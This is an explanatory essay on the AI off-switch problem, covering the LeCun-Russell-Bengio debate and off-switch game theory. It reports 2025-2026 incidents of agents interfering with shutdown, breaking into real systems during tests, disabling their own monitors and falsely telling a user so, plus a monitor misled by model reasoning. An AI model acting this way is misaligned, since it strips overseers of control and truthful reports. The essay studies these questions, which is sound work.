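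By the end, LeCun thought both sides accepted that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they perhaps still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building very powerful systems whose bad objectives were "(somehow) un-modifiable". Russell's argument is one explanation of how that could happen. If the coffee robot has a reason to protect its switch, it has the same reason to protect its objective, because it will fetch no more coffee if somebody reassigns it to sweeping floors.

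### Finding the faults in time

Both sides therefore expected faults but disagreed about whether ordinary engineering would find and fix them soon enough. LeCun cited as precedents early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars that had no seat belts. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Russell answered in his 2019 article that this culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail, and that it had not prevented Chernobyl or Fukushima.

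Engineers learned from the jetliners because each crash was limited and investigators could study the wreckage. The same method would work for AI if early failures are small, people notice them, and the machines do not interfere with repairs. Bengio doubted that these conditions would last. He argued that as agents become more powerful, they can more easily exploit gaps in their objectives, the damage grows, and people have less time to react. He suspected that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem and that Russell was not.

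### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, reported tests in which some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism, in some cases despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the interference to conflicting instructions and found that it disappeared once the models were told clearly that shutdown took priority. Palisade then reported that some models still interfered after receiving clearer instructions.

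Attributing a model's resistance to conflicting instructions does not entirely refute Russell's argument, because a model that puts finishing its task above allowing shutdown behaves much like his coffee robot. But where a clearer instruction stops the resistance, the safeguard was easy to add, as LeCun would have predicted, and a general drive to survive does not explain the behavior well.

More serious evidence came from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had put them online. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, pursuing their tasks even when doing so could cause harm. They also tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were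 real. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the assigned task.

This is strong evidence that a machine can do harm without malice, but not that machines have a general drive to survive, and some of it is evidence against such a drive. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, and one abandoned its attack after identifying its target as real. Anthropic thought that model may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued when researchers reran the episode.

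Other companies' agents have been less open. An OpenAI report in August 2026 described agents that broke into the company's own systems during tests and sometimes tried to conceal their behavior (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked*, 2026). In October, OpenAI described two more agents that had weakened the systems monitoring them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor, and a human teammate who relies on such reports is not really in charge of the agent.

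OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. It had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Only the second would come close to what Russell described, and even that would not show that the agents were trying to stay switched on.

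LeCun had already called the year's incidents "totally preventable" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But Russell had warned about a machine that does exactly what people ask at the expense of things they forgot to mention. LeCun's diagnosis also weakens his 2016 argument, which relied on engineers not making several stupid mistakes at once, because he now says that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

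Attempts to fix this behavior have had mixed results. In a recreation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model whose conduct worried Anthropic most, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic also tested LeCun's idea of using machines to police machines. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but another kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated.

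Bengio has become more alarmed since 2019, but LeCun has not. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) reports Bengio's worry that society is not ready for what is coming. At a press event in Seoul on October 12, 2026, a week before OpenAI's disclosure about monitoring, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed calls to slow development, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. He said current AI was not smart enough to control humanity and that, with proper safety standards, developing it was safer than building jet aircraft. He also expected progress to be gradual, so no all-powerful machine could appear suddenly.

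Gradual progress gives engineers time to correct the mistakes they notice. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it, and the company did not find it until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

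## Does uncertainty about human preferences keep the off switch usable?

Russell's remedy for the coffee robot was to make it unsure what people want. In November 2016 he and three Berkeley colleagues proved a theorem about when such a robot leaves its off switch alone. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the robot has sound beliefs and that the human chooses well. Most of the later work examines what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

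### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0. The robot and the human always receive the same payoff.

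A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By deferring, the robot keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones, so deferring is worth E[U | U>0]·P(U>0), the average value of the action when it is good times the probability that it is good. Shutting down would forfeit that whole amount. Acting at once would add the bad outcomes back in, at an expected cost of E[−U | U<0]·P(U<0). The gain from deferring over the robot's next best choice is therefore the smaller of the two:

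Δ = min{ E[U | U>0]·P(U>0), E[−U | U<0]·P(U<0) }

Neither quantity can be negative, so deferring is never a mistake. If the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad, both quantities are positive and deferring is strictly best.

This works only because a human's press of the switch gives the robot information about U. If lightning might hit the switch instead, it would cancel good and bad actions alike, and the robot would do at least as well by deciding for itself. A robot that already knows U also learns nothing by waiting, and it has reason not to defer to a human who might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

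### Confidence and human error

Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) retells an example from Russell's 2019 book. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60 percent chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, 8 more than booking without asking.

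Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, regardless of the stakes. Rob loses some good bookings and makes some bad ones, which are worth −20 on average. Asking is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e, so Rob does better by booking without asking once e exceeds about 31 percent. Few people would be wrong that often about their own hotels. But if Rob learns enough about Alice to rule out any value below −5, he does better by booking without asking once e exceeds about 0.7 percent.

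| Rob's range for U | Chance the booking is bad | Value of booking unasked | Value of asking a reliable Alice | Error rate above which Rob books unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −5 to +60 | 8% | 27.5 | 27.7 | 0.7% |

Rob never becomes certain in these examples. Even in the last row, he still thinks there is an 8 percent chance that Alice would be better off without the hotel. Russell's second principle forbids complete certainty, but a robot can stop deferring long before it is certain.

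That is reasonable if Rob's beliefs are accurate, since his questions would then do more harm than good. But a robot with inaccurate beliefs makes the same calculation. Although designers could make the robot doubt more than the evidence warrants, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra doubt reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control very capable machines this way.

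The kind of mistakes people make also matters. The table assumes that Alice is as likely to err about a disastrous booking as about a trivial one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead consider a human who approves with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Such a person errs mostly when little is at stake, which makes deference much more robust. Suppose the range is −10 to +90 and Alice errs only about hotels worth between −5 and +5 to her. Even if she is wrong about all of those, asking is worth 40.25 and booking unasked is worth 40. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

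Neth doubts that human errors are so harmless. People lie about what they want, deceive themselves and send misleading signals for strategic reasons, so a robot that is willing to learn from them may still not obey them. In his version of the −10 to +90 case, Alice's answer is misleading 2 percent of the time. Rob would be willing to listen to her, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. If she refused, he would put the chance that she really meant it at about 84 percent and still book, because a good booking gains 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5.

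One reply is that Rob is right not to defer, given what he believes. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about them may be just as hard. Neth adapts another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot confident that people would accept the orange sky might go ahead without asking.

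Neth also questions whether robots will always want to learn. The theorem resembles a classic result that free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. That result applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent designed to give extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. These points show that a robot may not always want to learn, but not how often it would refuse to defer. Neth replies that a single refusal could be catastrophic and that nobody has shown refusals to be rare.

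### A robot that knows more than its owner

The human in the original game knows exactly what the action is worth, but a person supervising a superintelligent machine would not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives each player some information that the other lacks.

In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Modern code is worth 5 on version 2.0 but −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the machine.

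If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best plan therefore has the assistant bypass the person half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same payoff.

She would presumably agree to this plan in advance, since it makes her better off. But she cannot see the code, so she cannot tell whether an assistant is bypassing her for her own good or has misjudged what she wants.

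An assistant can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows. But when the person knows only some of it, Garber and colleagues found cases in which telling the person more, or the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less often. Letting the two communicate a little can have the same effect. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make the decision, but that would be hard for a machine that observes far more than people can read.

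Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out a related gap. Their game consists of one decision, and the robot can learn about U only from the human's choice. A robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn about U from that source and then decide for itself.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the human send information before the robot chooses. In their example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates her tastes from the comparisons. They confirm that if the human sometimes errs, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 comparisons, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never deferred. They treat keeping a single estimate as equivalent to using an ordinary neural network, and they conclude that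 even a rough representation of uncertainty is better than none. If answering the robot is a burden to the human, a robot that is certain of her tastes will not defer even if she is perfectly rational.

They interpret any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, an interpretation the original game also allows. This makes the results sound more alarming than they are. An assistant that books a hotel without asking has not necessarily disabled its off switch, and Alice may still be able to cancel the booking.

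### Mistakes that learning does not correct

An off switch is most valuable when something else has gone wrong, perhaps in the software that is supposed to make the robot defer. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), considers a robot choosing between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That robot values the risky option at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the human says, even though it is still uncertain about θ.

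A shutdown command does not help if the robot may decline it. Hard-coding the robot to obey gives the human control again, unless the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down would also make a robot without the fault shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as an assistance game in which the robot can prevent or cause its own shutdown, and its designers want it to do neither.

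*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether the behavior of uncertain robots is "a feature" or "a bug", since a robot that overrules a confused human may be helping that person. Carey considers it a bug. He wants a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. He thinks this design is feasible within Russell's framework, so his result is a reason to supplement uncertainty rather than abandon it.

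*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) departs further from Russell. It replaces the single objective with separate rewards in strict order of priority, so the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. Programmers could get the safety rewards wrong too, though a short list of safety rules is presumably easier to check than a full account of human values. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is closer to Russell's original idea. It argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying a shutdown request and evading it, because evading it shows less respect for those preferences. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply to Carey's faulty robot, which doesn't care about the right thing.

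Designers also cannot count on the robot to learn what people want by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behavior as the product of a reward function (what a person wants) and a planner (how she tries to get it). An observer sees only the behavior, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior. She might want exactly what she does and pursue it flawlessly, want nothing and act mechanically, or want the opposite and be perfectly bad at getting it.

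Scientists usually deal with this ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. That makes matters worse here, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest, while a realistic one must include forgetfulness, bias and poor planning. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any sensible explanation has a mirror image of about the same complexity, with every preference reversed. A robot that adopted the mirror image would conclude that a person pressing the off switch wanted it to keep running. Further observation would never correct this mistake, because both explanations predict the same behavior.

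Nobody would build that robot on purpose. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share some assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann propose building some of these into the robot. A robot could still learn from behavior, but their argument means that some of its beliefs about human values must come from its designers. If the designers get those beliefs wrong, the robot will also misread a person's attempt to switch it off.

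### Why the human has a reason to teach

People can help a robot work out what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the assistance game, of which the off-switch game is a small example. In this game the human and the robot share a reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, their actions a_H and a_R, and a parameter θ that only the human knows. If the robot misunderstands θ, the human gets less reward, so she gains by making herself clear.

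In the example, θ is the value of a paper clip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she wanted staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own output is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is worth 0.02 less than if she had made two staples, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

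A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would misread her, because it would assume she is doing what is best for her at the time. But a lesson is still behavior that the robot must interpret, so teaching does not avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It helps if the robot already has roughly the right idea of how people teach.

### From paper clips to houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, tests a much larger game in the video game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, and the assistant has to guess the design, out of more than 10^400 possibilities, from what the player does. Both gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose one for each wrong change.

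A standard learning method did badly because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of its neural network predicts the blueprint and another predicts the player's next move. The program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

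With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 70.8 to 79.8 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues then had real people each build the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert.

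This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a scale that had seemed infeasible. But a program can check a Minecraft house by counting the blocks that differ from an exact blueprint, and there is no such blueprint for human values. The study also did not include a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for training chatbots, which favors the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

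The experiment did not test shutdown, because the assistant had no off switch to protect or disable. The assistant did learn from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. That is encouraging, but accepting a correction is easier than leaving alone a switch that it could disable. To help the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own moves, but they warned that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by keeping the human from acting.

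### Use in 2026

There is no public sign that the leading laboratories train their main models by solving assistance games. In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues described RLHF as part of the dominant approach and left the use of assistance games for language models to future work. They argue that RLHF gives a model little reason to ask what a user means, because it rewards single answers that people rate highly. They also argue that it can reward a model for fooling its raters.

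University researchers have begun to apply the idea to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates how much an answer would improve its work and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble. On household planning tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences without extra training. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as they reasoned more.

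The users in these tests were language models simulating people, and the assistant faced no shutdown decision. When users could easily correct its answers afterward, the assistant often concluded that asking first was pointless. That is sensible for trivia questions but would be a poor habit in a machine whose mistakes nobody can reverse.

Russell still thinks the industry is pursuing the wrong goal. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that in the fall of 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell commented, "I think it's about time". InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same interview, says he now regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. People take it to mean a machine that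 knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.
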